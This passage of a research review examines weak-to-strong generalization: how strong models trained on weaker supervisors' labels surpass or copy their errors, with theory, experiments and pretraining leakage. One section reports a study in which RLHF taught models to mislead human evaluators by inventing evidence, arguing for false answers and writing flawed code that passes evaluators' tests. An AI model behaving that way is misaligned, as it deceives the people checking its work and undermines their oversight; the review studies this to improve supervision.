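The proof is geometric. The student is the closest point in the set to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By an extension of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite data and a truth slightly outside the set, with added error terms that shrink as the number of labels grows and as the student's best possible function approaches the truth.

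In their experiments, the gain was close to the misfit on synthetic data, three molecular prediction datasets, and two language tasks that involved scoring essays and reviews. They also used the inequality to choose among eight supervisors for the molecular tasks, by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and taking the lowest result. This picked the most accurate student on two datasets, but on the third it picked one with an error of 5.00 when another had 3.84. Some of the differences were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra terms were too large to ignore. The method also requires the supervisor's true error, which future supervisors would not know.

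The condition that the student can represent the truth matters as much as the misfit. When Charikar and colleagues had the more capable model supervise the less capable one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. People supervising a superhuman model could measure how often it disagreed with them, but they could not tell from that whether it had improved on their judgement or misunderstood the task.

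The theorem's setting also differs somewhat from that of the language model experiments, which mostly involved classification and adjusted all of a model's weights. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a broader family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy, and so to classification. It also partly relaxes the convexity requirement by allowing the student to be a weighted combination of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

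### When mistakes are expensive to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a student can correct its supervisor's errors and also do well on kinds of examples that the supervisor never labelled. The main condition, called expansion, is roughly that examples with wrong labels, or with no label, have many neighbours with correct labels.

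Suppose a dataset contains five rewordings of the same question, and the supervisor gets one of them wrong. A student that treats all five alike must disagree with either one label or four, so it fits the labels best by giving the right answer every time. If the supervisor gets four of them wrong, the student fits the labels best by giving the wrong answer every time.

The benefit depends on the student being unable to distinguish the mislabelled example from its neighbours. A model that understands its supervisor well might be able to do this. For example, if people tend to misjudge a question when it contains a double negative, a student that has learned this can give the wrong answer to that version and the right answer to the other four. It then matches all five labels, so copying the mistake does not worsen its fit to the others.

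### A Bayesian puzzle

EleutherAI describes the effect in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's imperfect rules than for the truth, but the student has a higher prior on the truth.

Suppose that pretraining gives a student odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of answering correctly over answering as its supervisor would, and that each wrong label doubles the relative odds of imitation while correct labels change nothing. The student is still more likely to answer correctly after nine wrong labels, but more likely to imitate after ten. If imitation is more salient, so that the odds start at 10 to 1, four wrong labels are enough. Real networks do not learn this neatly, but the example is consistent with the students that improved at first and then got worse with more training.

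*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a LessWrong post (2025), points out that a strong model should be able to represent everything a weak one can, so with enough labels it should learn to imitate the weak model exactly. The post's explanation for why strong students do not end up as perfect copies is that a student may contain all of its supervisor's hypotheses without containing the supervisor's mixture of them.

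The post's example is a weak model that gives equal probability to two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Flips sampled from this model one at a time look like flips of a fair coin. A student whose only hypotheses are the two one-sided coins cannot reproduce that pattern. One commenter objected that this teacher would produce either all heads or all tails, so it was unfair to expect the student to have a fair-coin hypothesis. The author conceded that the example was badly chosen and offered another, in which 90% of a teacher's samples are aligned and 10% are misaligned. To imitate this teacher, the student needs a hypothesis for the 90–10 mixture. If its only hypotheses are "aligned" and "misaligned", it may settle on "aligned" and surpass its teacher.

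On this account, a student has to be much stronger than its supervisor to copy it faithfully, just as emulating an old games console takes a far more powerful computer than the console itself. The protection against copied errors should therefore disappear once the gap is large enough. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors, because copying could decline over the range of sizes that Burns and colleagues tested and increase beyond it. Their experiment doesn't show where such a turning point would be.

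The post proposes treating weak labels as soft evidence, so that each label shifts the odds by a limited factor, and capping their total influence. Without the cap, the student would still drift into imitation, only more slowly. In the invented case, a cap at a factor of 100 would leave the first student at 10 to 1 in favour of answering correctly, but the student that started at 10 to 1 would still imitate. The right cap therefore depends on how salient imitation is to the student, which the supervisor would not know. The author says that the formal details are unfinished and that the idea offers no additional hope of superhuman performance.

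A more immediate concern in the same post is that pretraining data may contain text written by AI systems. If GPT-4 had been pretrained on a lot of output from a fine-tuned GPT-2, it might have been able to mimic that supervisor easily. Weak-to-strong experiments on models pretrained on recent web text could therefore involve more imitation than the original experiments. Researchers could test this by pretraining a student on a lot of its supervisor's output, which would give it a familiarity with its supervisor similar to the familiarity future models will have with people.

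## How small models' errors differ from people's

Human supervisors would mislabel different examples than small models do. A small language model errs mostly because it lacks the capacity to do the task. People also err because they are tired, uninformed or prejudiced, or because a confident answer persuades them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites research in which evaluators overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

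People often err in the same direction, which limits the value of asking more people. Suppose five reviewers are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 16%. If all five get the same questions wrong, the majority is still wrong on 30%.

A supervisor's error structure is which examples it gets wrong and how predictable those errors are, as distinct from how many it makes. The small models in the weak-to-strong experiment had a convenient error structure in one respect. Their labels on the language tasks were probabilities, which Burns and colleagues found were typically well calibrated, so answers given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. The probabilities therefore indicated to the student which labels were doubtful. Human labellers often give only an answer, and when they do state their confidence, it can be badly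 wrong.

Human errors enter the reward modelling task through the answer key, which consists of labellers' preferences. If a labeller chose the worse of two replies because it was longer, a student that makes the same choice is marked correct. The task can therefore show whether a student surpasses a small model, but not whether it would surpass the labellers.

### Six supervisors with the same accuracy

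In Appendix E.2, Burns and colleagues separated the structure of errors from their number. They compared a real weak model with five artificial supervisors. To make each artificial one, they took the correct labels for a dataset and flipped just enough of them to match the weak model's error rate. The six supervisors were wrong on different examples:

- the examples the weak model got wrong
- examples chosen at random
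- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

Since the supervisors were equally accurate and the ceiling was the same, any difference in PGR had to come from the student. The differences were large and varied between datasets. Students overfitted to errors on the longest prompts much faster than to the weak model's errors, while with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

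Two hypothetical supervisors that are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions can have very different effects on a student. One makes its errors at random, so the correct answer is the more likely label for every question, and a student with enough data can approach the ceiling. The other is wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions. A student can match its labels perfectly by reversing the correct answer on those questions, but it then scores only 70%, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

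None of the artificial error patterns came from people, though two have plausible human counterparts. Tired reviewers may do worst on long material, and a popular misconception could lead people to reject correct answers that a strong model gives confidently. The artificial versions are more extreme than in real life, because the supervisors were wrong on every example of the chosen type. Burns and colleagues note that it is easy to pick errors that generalize well, such as random noise, but that the errors worth studying are the ones people make.

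Theory also separates systematic errors from random ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified student that has to find one correct direction in a space with many dimensions. Let r be the student's distance from the correct answer. When the student is already fairly close, the average training step pulls it towards the answer with a strength of at least

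μr² − φr

Here μ describes how steeply the error rises away from the correct answer, and φ is an upper limit on the systematic bias that the supervisor adds to the training signal. The expression is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ, so the proof guarantees progress only down to that distance. With μ at 0.5 and φ at 0.1, the guarantee stops at a distance of 0.2, and halving φ would halve that distance. More examples can average out random noise with a mean of zero, which does not contribute to φ, but they cannot remove the bias. The paper is mainly about why the student needs pretraining to start close enough to the correct answer, and its mathematical setting is far simpler than a language model.

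### Training only on what people can judge

People tend to be reliable on easy cases and unreliable on hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalization isolates this pattern. The experimenter trains a model only on correct labels for easy examples, then tests it on hard ones. This is a cleaner test than using the six supervisors because the labels contain no errors for the model to copy, so any shortfall comes from the missing hard examples.

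In Appendix C, Burns and colleagues first tried training models on easy problems and testing them on harder ones with chess puzzles. The website that supplied the puzzles gives each one an Elo rating, a difficulty score based on how often people solve it. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on all puzzles and separately on those rated 2000 or more. The models did well on the whole test set and often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On those rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The rating is an imperfect measure of how hard the models' task was, because it covers the whole sequence of moves and the models had to find only the first.

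The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so the researchers made two substitutes. One was the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, got an example right. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels. Accuracy still generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training data, though for small models it fell again once the examples became too hard to fit. Large models often did well even when trained on easy examples.

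The other substitute used GPT-4 to pick the easier question from each pair. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well. GPT-4's rankings agreed fairly well with human difficulty levels in mathematics but poorly on some language tasks, where it tended to rate long questions as hard. Noisy rankings would have put some hard questions in the "easy" set, making the result look better than it should.

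Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used difficulty measures that mostly reflect human effort, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama 2 70B. They compared three versions of a model on hard questions and defined the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

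"Easy" and "hard" are the scores after training on easy or hard examples, and "unsupervised" is the score when the model is given only the question. If those scores are 58%, 60% and 50%, SGR is 8/10, or 80%. PGR uses the weak supervisor as its baseline, but Hase and colleagues used the untrained strong model because it can already be much better than a trained weak one.

In the main experiments, which used only a handful of examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four datasets, but did worse on hard mathematics word problems. Training on high-school science questions prepared models for college questions nearly as well as training on college questions did, and this held for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

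Results weakened as the gap in difficulty between the training examples and the test widened. On a test of college-level science and mathematics, examples from eighth-grade science gave an SGR of 74%, and examples from third-grade science gave 57%. The third-grade examples still helped a lot, but the decline is a reason for caution about extrapolating to superhuman systems, because the size of the gap between them and people is unknown.

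Easy data can be better than hard data when the hard data is badly labelled. A simple classifier on the model's internal features performed better on the college questions when trained on easy examples with 10% wrong labels than on hard examples with 20% wrong labels. A developer might therefore do better to discard the questions that people find hard than to collect poor labels for them.

The chess result is much less encouraging. Training on easy puzzles did not help at all with the hardest ones, so it would score about zero or below on Hase and colleagues' measure. The difference may be because a few science questions are enough to make a model use facts it already has, whereas easy chess puzzles reward habits that fail in hard positions. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They also had to use questions for which people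 had reliable answers, so they could not test anything like an unsolved scientific problem.

The later paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) notes that training a model to produce answers to easy problems often fails to carry over to hard ones. It proposes training a verifier on easy problems instead, then using it to supervise another model's attempts at hard ones. For this to work, the ability to recognise good answers must transfer better than the ability to produce them.

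"Fuzzy" research tasks are those where nobody can easily tell whether the work is good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' performance on them probably comes from training on similar tasks, with human feedback or an AI's own critique as the signal. It considers this more likely than what some people expect, which is that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually carry over to fuzzy ones. If the paper is right, performance on fuzzy tasks should suffer where the feedback is unreliable.

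Easy-to-hard generalization is also difficult to use with people in practice because someone has to decide which questions are easy. A person who has overlooked a security flaw in a program usually labels the program safe, rather than too hard to judge. The method avoids human error only to the extent that people know which questions they can't judge reliably.

Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders supervise a strong model, which would test whether small models' errors can stand in for people's, but they did not run the experiment. Hase and colleagues used third-grade questions with correct answers, so their experiment reproduced the limits of what a third-grader can answer but none of the mistakes a third-grader would make beyond those limits. A direct test would ask children to label a full range of questions, then train one student model on their labels, another on labels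 from an equally accurate small model, and a third on equally accurate labels with random errors. If the first two student models performed alike, small models would be reasonable substitutes for third-grade supervisors.

### Blind spots from limited experience

A supervisor may also have learned from unrepresentative cases. If it has seen cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts, it may rely on the background and mislabel a cow standing on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when a student learns from such labels.

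Two proportions matter in their theory. One is the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand, in the data that trained the supervisor. The other is their share in the data that the supervisor then labels for the student. Call them a and b. If the student has plenty of labels and represents the difference between usual and unusual cases in an entirely different way from its supervisor, then on a test set with equal numbers of both the errors are proportional to

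supervisor: p + (0.5 − a)² · m

student: 1 + (b − a)² · m

The number p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the two groups. The number m measures how far apart the groups are in that representation.

Suppose p = 5, m = 100, and unusual cases make up 40% of the supervisor's training data. If they also make up 40% of the student's data, the supervisor's error is 6 and the student's is 1. If they make up only 10%, the student's error rises to 10 and the student does worse than its supervisor. This happens because the supervisor's mistakes cancel out best over the mix of cases it was trained on. When the mix changes, some no longer cancel, and even unlimited labels cannot remove the error that remains.

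Liu and colleagues then tested this on four image datasets, training only a final classifier on top of fixed pretrained models. Some supervisors had learned from the original, skewed data, in which unusual cases made up at most 5%. Students outperformed these supervisors when their own data was equally skewed, but the improvement shrank as the students' data became more balanced, contrary to the usual advice to balance a dataset. When the supervisors had been trained on balanced data, a larger share of unusual cases in the students' data did help.

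The original weak-to-strong experiment avoided this problem. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor and the student on two halves of the same dataset, so both saw roughly the same mix of examples. People supervising a superhuman system would have learned from ordinary human experience but would have to judge situations that may look quite different. In this theory, that mismatch can turn a gain into a loss, and it is not one of the two disanalogies that Burns and colleagues named.

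### When supervisor and student share mistakes

In these experiments the supervisor's errors differ from those the student would have made on its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much that difference matters. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

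similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% if their errors were independent (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement.

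Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1–3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7–9 billion and trained them on 15 of the original language tasks, using the confidence loss. The less similar a supervisor and student were before training, the more the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflected the accuracy gap between the two models, and controlling for the gap reduced it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. The researchers note that they have not shown similarity to be the cause, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

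They did find that students learned from their supervisors as well as using what they already knew. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and a strong model trained on correct labels got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right and that strong model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
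| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and strong model combined, if either is right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46, which would fall to 0.33 with the combined figure as the ceiling. The usual strong ceiling is therefore lower than what a student could achieve if its supervisor has information the student lacks.

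This finding suggests that the original experiment may have been harder for its students, in one respect, than learning from people would be. Its supervisors and students were unusually alike, and a human supervisor might contribute more knowledge that the student lacks. But this advantage could shrink over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models within bands of similar ability, counting only pairs from different developers, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also cite earlier research on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

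Errors unlike a model's own may still be easy for it to copy. A future model might never make a certain human mistake and still predict exactly when people make it. Goel and colleagues' result suggests it is good for a supervisor's errors to be unlike the model's own, but the copying experiments suggest it is bad for them to be easy to predict. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

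### When training changes the errors

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels a fixed dataset before the student trains on it, so the student cannot affect which labels are wrong. In RLHF, people judge answers that the model has learned to produce to win their approval, so training can steer the model towards answers that people misjudge.

Wen and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from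 the model before or after RLHF.

For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two very simple tests, which imitated how their evaluators had checked code in a pilot study.

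| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong human judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

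The models barely became more accurate, but they got better at convincing evaluators to accept wrong answers, often with high confidence. On the passages, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. On the programming task, they wrote partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests, were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

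The short time limits probably made evaluators easier to mislead, and a 7-billion-parameter model is not superhuman. But the evaluators were real people, the training process was fairly ordinary, and nobody had told the models to deceive. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it did no better than chance on their models. So errors that researchers plant may be a poor guide to those that arise in training.

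The training that the evaluators were supposed to guide lowered their accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points. A small supervisor with a fixed set of labels cannot reproduce this effect, because its accuracy stays the same throughout training and the experimenter can measure it once.

### Which conclusions depend on error structure

Small models' errors need not resemble people's to show that a student can surpass its supervisor, since an example with any supervisor is enough. But predicting how far a student will surpass its supervisor requires knowing how the supervisor's errors are structured. The six supervisors had the same accuracy and gave very different results, so a forecast based only on the error rate of human labels leaves out much of what determines the outcome.

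The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes disagreement with individual labels less severely, and found no improvement over ordinary training. Liu and colleagues, whose supervisors had learned from skewed data, used the same kind of loss to retrain students on the examples where the students were most confident. Their method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and both the loss and the selection of examples contributed. The studies also differed in their data, since the first used mostly text and the second used images. Still, a researcher who dropped the loss after the first result would have missed its benefit in the second study.

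Burns and colleagues found something similar when they kept only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70–80%. With human supervisors, it could do harm if they are most confident about persuasive wrong answers, as some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators were.

This problem affects the forecast that plain RLHF will not be enough for superhuman systems less than it affects the rankings, because Wen and colleagues' evidence for the forecast comes from human evaluators. They found that approval can rise while accuracy stays almost flat, even with models that are far from superhuman. Their results can't be used to predict PGR.

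## Whether the tested skills were already visible in pretraining data

How far a student surpasses its supervisor also depends on what the student learned in pretraining. The pretraining data for the students in Burns and colleagues' language experiments probably included good human answers to questions much like those in the tests, a problem called pretraining leakage. A superhuman model's pretraining data would not include such answers for its best skills, because no human could have written them.

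Without demonstrations in its pretraining data, a model may have knowledge that it has never learned to express as an answer. For example, a system that learned to design circuits by trial and error in a simulator might track internally whether a part will overheat without ever having read or written a sentence about overheating. Training on labels would then have to connect that knowledge to an answer for the first time.

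### Three degrees of exposure

A model's exposure to a task before the experiment can take three forms:

- It saw the test questions themselves, with their answers, and may simply remember them.
- It saw similar questions with good answers, for example on online forums, and learned the skill from them.
- It saw no demonstrations of the skill and acquired it some other way, such as by finding patterns in unlabelled data or through reinforcement learning.

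Researchers can't easily rule out that a model has seen even the exact test questions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that anyone who uses a pretrained model also brings in its whole pretraining dataset, so they can never be sure that a task is new to it. Writing new questions after a model's training has ended prevents memorisation, but the model will still have read similar questions, which is enough for the disanalogy to apply.

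The three task families in the original study probably differed in how much they appeared in pretraining data. The language benchmarks were public, whereas the ChatGPT preference data was OpenAI's own. Plain fine-tuning recovered much less of the performance gap on the preference data, which would be expected if leakage inflated the language results. But the tasks also differ in other ways, including how much people disagree about the right answer, so the comparison is weak evidence.

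### Image models that had seen no labels

In Appendix D.1, Burns and colleagues describe an experiment using ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying images. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, so they had never seen labels for ImageNet or any other classification task.

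AlexNet labelled 40,000 images. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each DINO model to predict AlexNet's labels, and tested it on another 10,000 images.

| Student model | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student's accuracy rose more (7.6 percentage points, compared with 4.1), but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much higher. Both PGRs are in the range that plain fine-tuning reached on the language tasks. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining data contained no demonstrations of the task.

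The experiment still differs from the future problem. People can easily name the object in a photograph, and they chose the categories, often because the objects in each one look alike. A model that groups similar images together has therefore learned much of what the task requires before it sees any labels. A superhuman judgement, such as whether a complicated program contains a hidden vulnerability, may not correspond to such an obvious grouping.

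Another limitation is the linear probe, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and can only reweight its features. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether full fine-tuning on weak labels would elicit the skill. The probe may also have helped the students by preventing them from copying some of AlexNet's mistakes, just as the student in the invented multiplication example couldn't copy mistakes that required adding a constant.

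The experiment also does not show how much leakage inflated the language results, because it used different models, a different task and a different training method. Measuring that would require two language models that differed only in whether their pretraining data contained demonstrations of the task.

### Chess and the untrained baseline

The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. All the players had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues wrote their puzzles in the same format, so a model could attempt one without fine-tuning by predicting the next move. Solving a puzzle is similar but not identical to predicting moves in those games, because the solver must find the best move rather than the one someone played.

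This zero-shot performance, meaning performance without training or examples for the task, improved with model size. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse at chess than they would have been without that training.

PGR can hide this because it uses the supervisor's score as its baseline. Suppose a supervisor solves 30% of puzzles, the large model solves 50% without training, the student solves 45% after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is 70%. PGR is 15/40, or about 0.38, which looks like a partial success even though training on the weak labels lowered the model's score by 5 percentage points. With the untrained model as the baseline, as in Hase and colleagues' measure, the score would be −5/20, or −0.25.

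Weak labels do not always have this effect. Goel and colleagues found that, on average, training on weak labels raised the student's score about 66% as much as training on correct labels would have.

The chess results also suggest that leakage does not always make elicitation easy. The models had been pretrained on games in the test's format, yet plain fine-tuning recovered little of the performance gap when the supervisor was very weak. Pretraining on games improved the models' unaided performance, but did not prevent bad labels from impairing it.

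### Whether leakage favours prompting

On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, using correct labels for both. Prompting did badly at most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. They concluded that the relevant knowledge was fairly easy to elicit from these models. Accuracy fell when the examples in the prompt were labelled by a weaker model instead. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting with these weak labels.

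Their conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning assumes that prompts work best when they resemble text to which the model assigns high probability. A clean test would use two tasks of similar difficulty, only one of which appeared in the pretraining data. If prompting scored 80% on the familiar task and 60% on the unfamiliar one, while fine-tuning scored 82% and 74%, the result would support the conjecture, because the drop would be 20 points for prompting and 8 for fine-tuning.

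The chess results fit the conjecture, since models prompted to continue a game record beat some of those fine-tuned on weak labels. But the two groups differed both in whether they received weak labels and in whether they were prompted or fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. The DINO experiment can't isolate it either, because image models of that kind don't take prompts.

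*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) shows that familiarity with a benchmark is not enough to make a prompt without examples work. On three popular public benchmarks, the zero-shot accuracy of pretrained Llama 3 models was often no better than guessing, even with a highly optimized prompt, although the same models did well after fine-tuning. If leakage does favour prompting, the benefit may depend on including examples in the prompt.

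### What pretraining contributes without answers

Pretraining could help a student even if the data contained no demonstrations of the tested skill. Yao and colleagues show this with their simplified student, which must find one correct direction in a d-dimensional space. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the inputs without using the correct answers. The student starts from that direction and then trains on weak labels.

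Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost certainly close to a right angle from the correct one. If 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between the two is typically around 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.01. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, when the task is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to d, this student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. Even a moderately accurate supervisor will therefore outperform it.

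If pretraining places the student close enough to the correct direction, the proof shows that the student is very likely to stay close while it trains on the weak labels. When d is large, its expected squared distance from the truth is at most about

s · (initial bound) + (1 − s) · (floor)

The weight s starts at 1 and shrinks with each training step. The floor depends on both the training step size and the supervisor's systematic bias. For example, if the initial bound is 0.6 and the floor is 0.1, the bound is 0.35 when s has fallen to 0.5.

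For the three activation functions the paper works through, the proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth. In simulations, training succeeded up to about 50 degrees away.

For leakage, the important assumption is that the data varies most along a direction close to the one that matters for the task. When this holds, pretraining can prepare a student for the task without showing it any answers, which may be what happened with DINO. The assumption might not hold for a superhuman skill that depends on a faint pattern in the data.

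Yao and colleagues also tracked the effect during the pretraining of two real language models, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student was a classifier trained on top of one of these versions, which was itself left unchanged. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families, and the task was to predict which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Students built on roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia-6.9B essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Students built on later versions did better, though their performance eventually levelled off and fluctuated.

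A linear probe's success at recovering the correct answers from a saved version of the model predicted the student's accuracy well, and better than the model's general loss on text did. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. Much of this is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on the same kind of features.

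These results support the claim that pretraining matters, but they can't show which part of it matters. A later version of a model has better general representations, but it has also been trained on more human opinions about what is helpful or harmful. Repeating the experiment with those opinions filtered out of the data would separate the two effects. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that principal component analysis leaves out much of what large models learn, and that other theoretical work obtains weak-to-strong gains without pretraining in special settings.

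*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student begins with more specific knowledge. The student is a two-layer neural network that has already learned roughly which features matter for each of several tasks. For example, it might have learned that the quality of a reply depends on some combination of 100 features out of 10,000, but not which combination. The weak supervisor specializes in one task and has nearly found the right combination for it. The student generates inputs, almost all of which vary only in the relevant features, and the supervisor labels them.

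Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can then find the combination in a number of training steps that grows as s^(3/2), where s is the number of relevant features. With 100 relevant features, this is 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On the same rough scale, a learner without this prior knowledge would need at least around 10,000 examples, one for each original feature.

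The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's estimate of the combination will be more accurate than the supervisor's. It explains how a weak supervisor can efficiently direct a student to knowledge the student already has, but it offers less explanation of how the student then surpasses the supervisor. Awano and Suzuki also show that, under certain conditions, this training preserves what the student knows about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase what it knows about related ones. They tested their results only on synthetic data. Their main assumption is in doubt here, because a model that has never seen a skill demonstrated may not have organized its knowledge in the way they assume.

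### Elicitation without any labels

If the labels only bring out what the student already knows, they may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels a dataset itself. They describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

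U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. For example, suppose the model is labelling comparisons of how harmless various acts are. Once it has labelled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true, it will assign a higher probability to the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labels that reflect a single concept therefore score well. The penalty for contradictions stops the model from labelling everything true.

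The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

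| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on people's labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | | 90.9% |
| Judging helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca) | | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Predicting an author's gender | 80.5% | | 79.7% |

Where correct labels were available for comparison, they improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. A high PGR on tasks like these may therefore be weak evidence of the quality of the supervision, because the student could have done almost as well without a supervisor. This would make weak-to-strong generalization less surprising, but also make the results a poor guide to tasks where the student depends more on the labels.

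In one such task, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A model can't discover an arbitrary preference from its own ideas about poetry, so someone has to provide information about what they want, which even faulty labels could do.

The gender task is the closest of these experiments to eliciting a superhuman skill. The model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time on a sample of the test, compared with about 80% for the model using ICM. But being better than people at a task doesn't mean that the task was absent from pretraining. Writers often reveal their gender, so a model that has read far more of the web than any person could may have seen vast numbers of examples effectively labeled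 with the answer.

Wen and colleagues also could not check whether Llama's pretraining data contained the benchmark questions. They point out that the same approach worked on production data that was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data. They trained one reward model on ICM labels and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about equally on average, with the ICM version better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, although the model had presumably read many similar conversations.

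*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods could work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe relative to the pretrained model, which keeps training close to what the model learned in pretraining. The theory also suggests a weakness, because the simplest pattern in the data may not be the one people care about.

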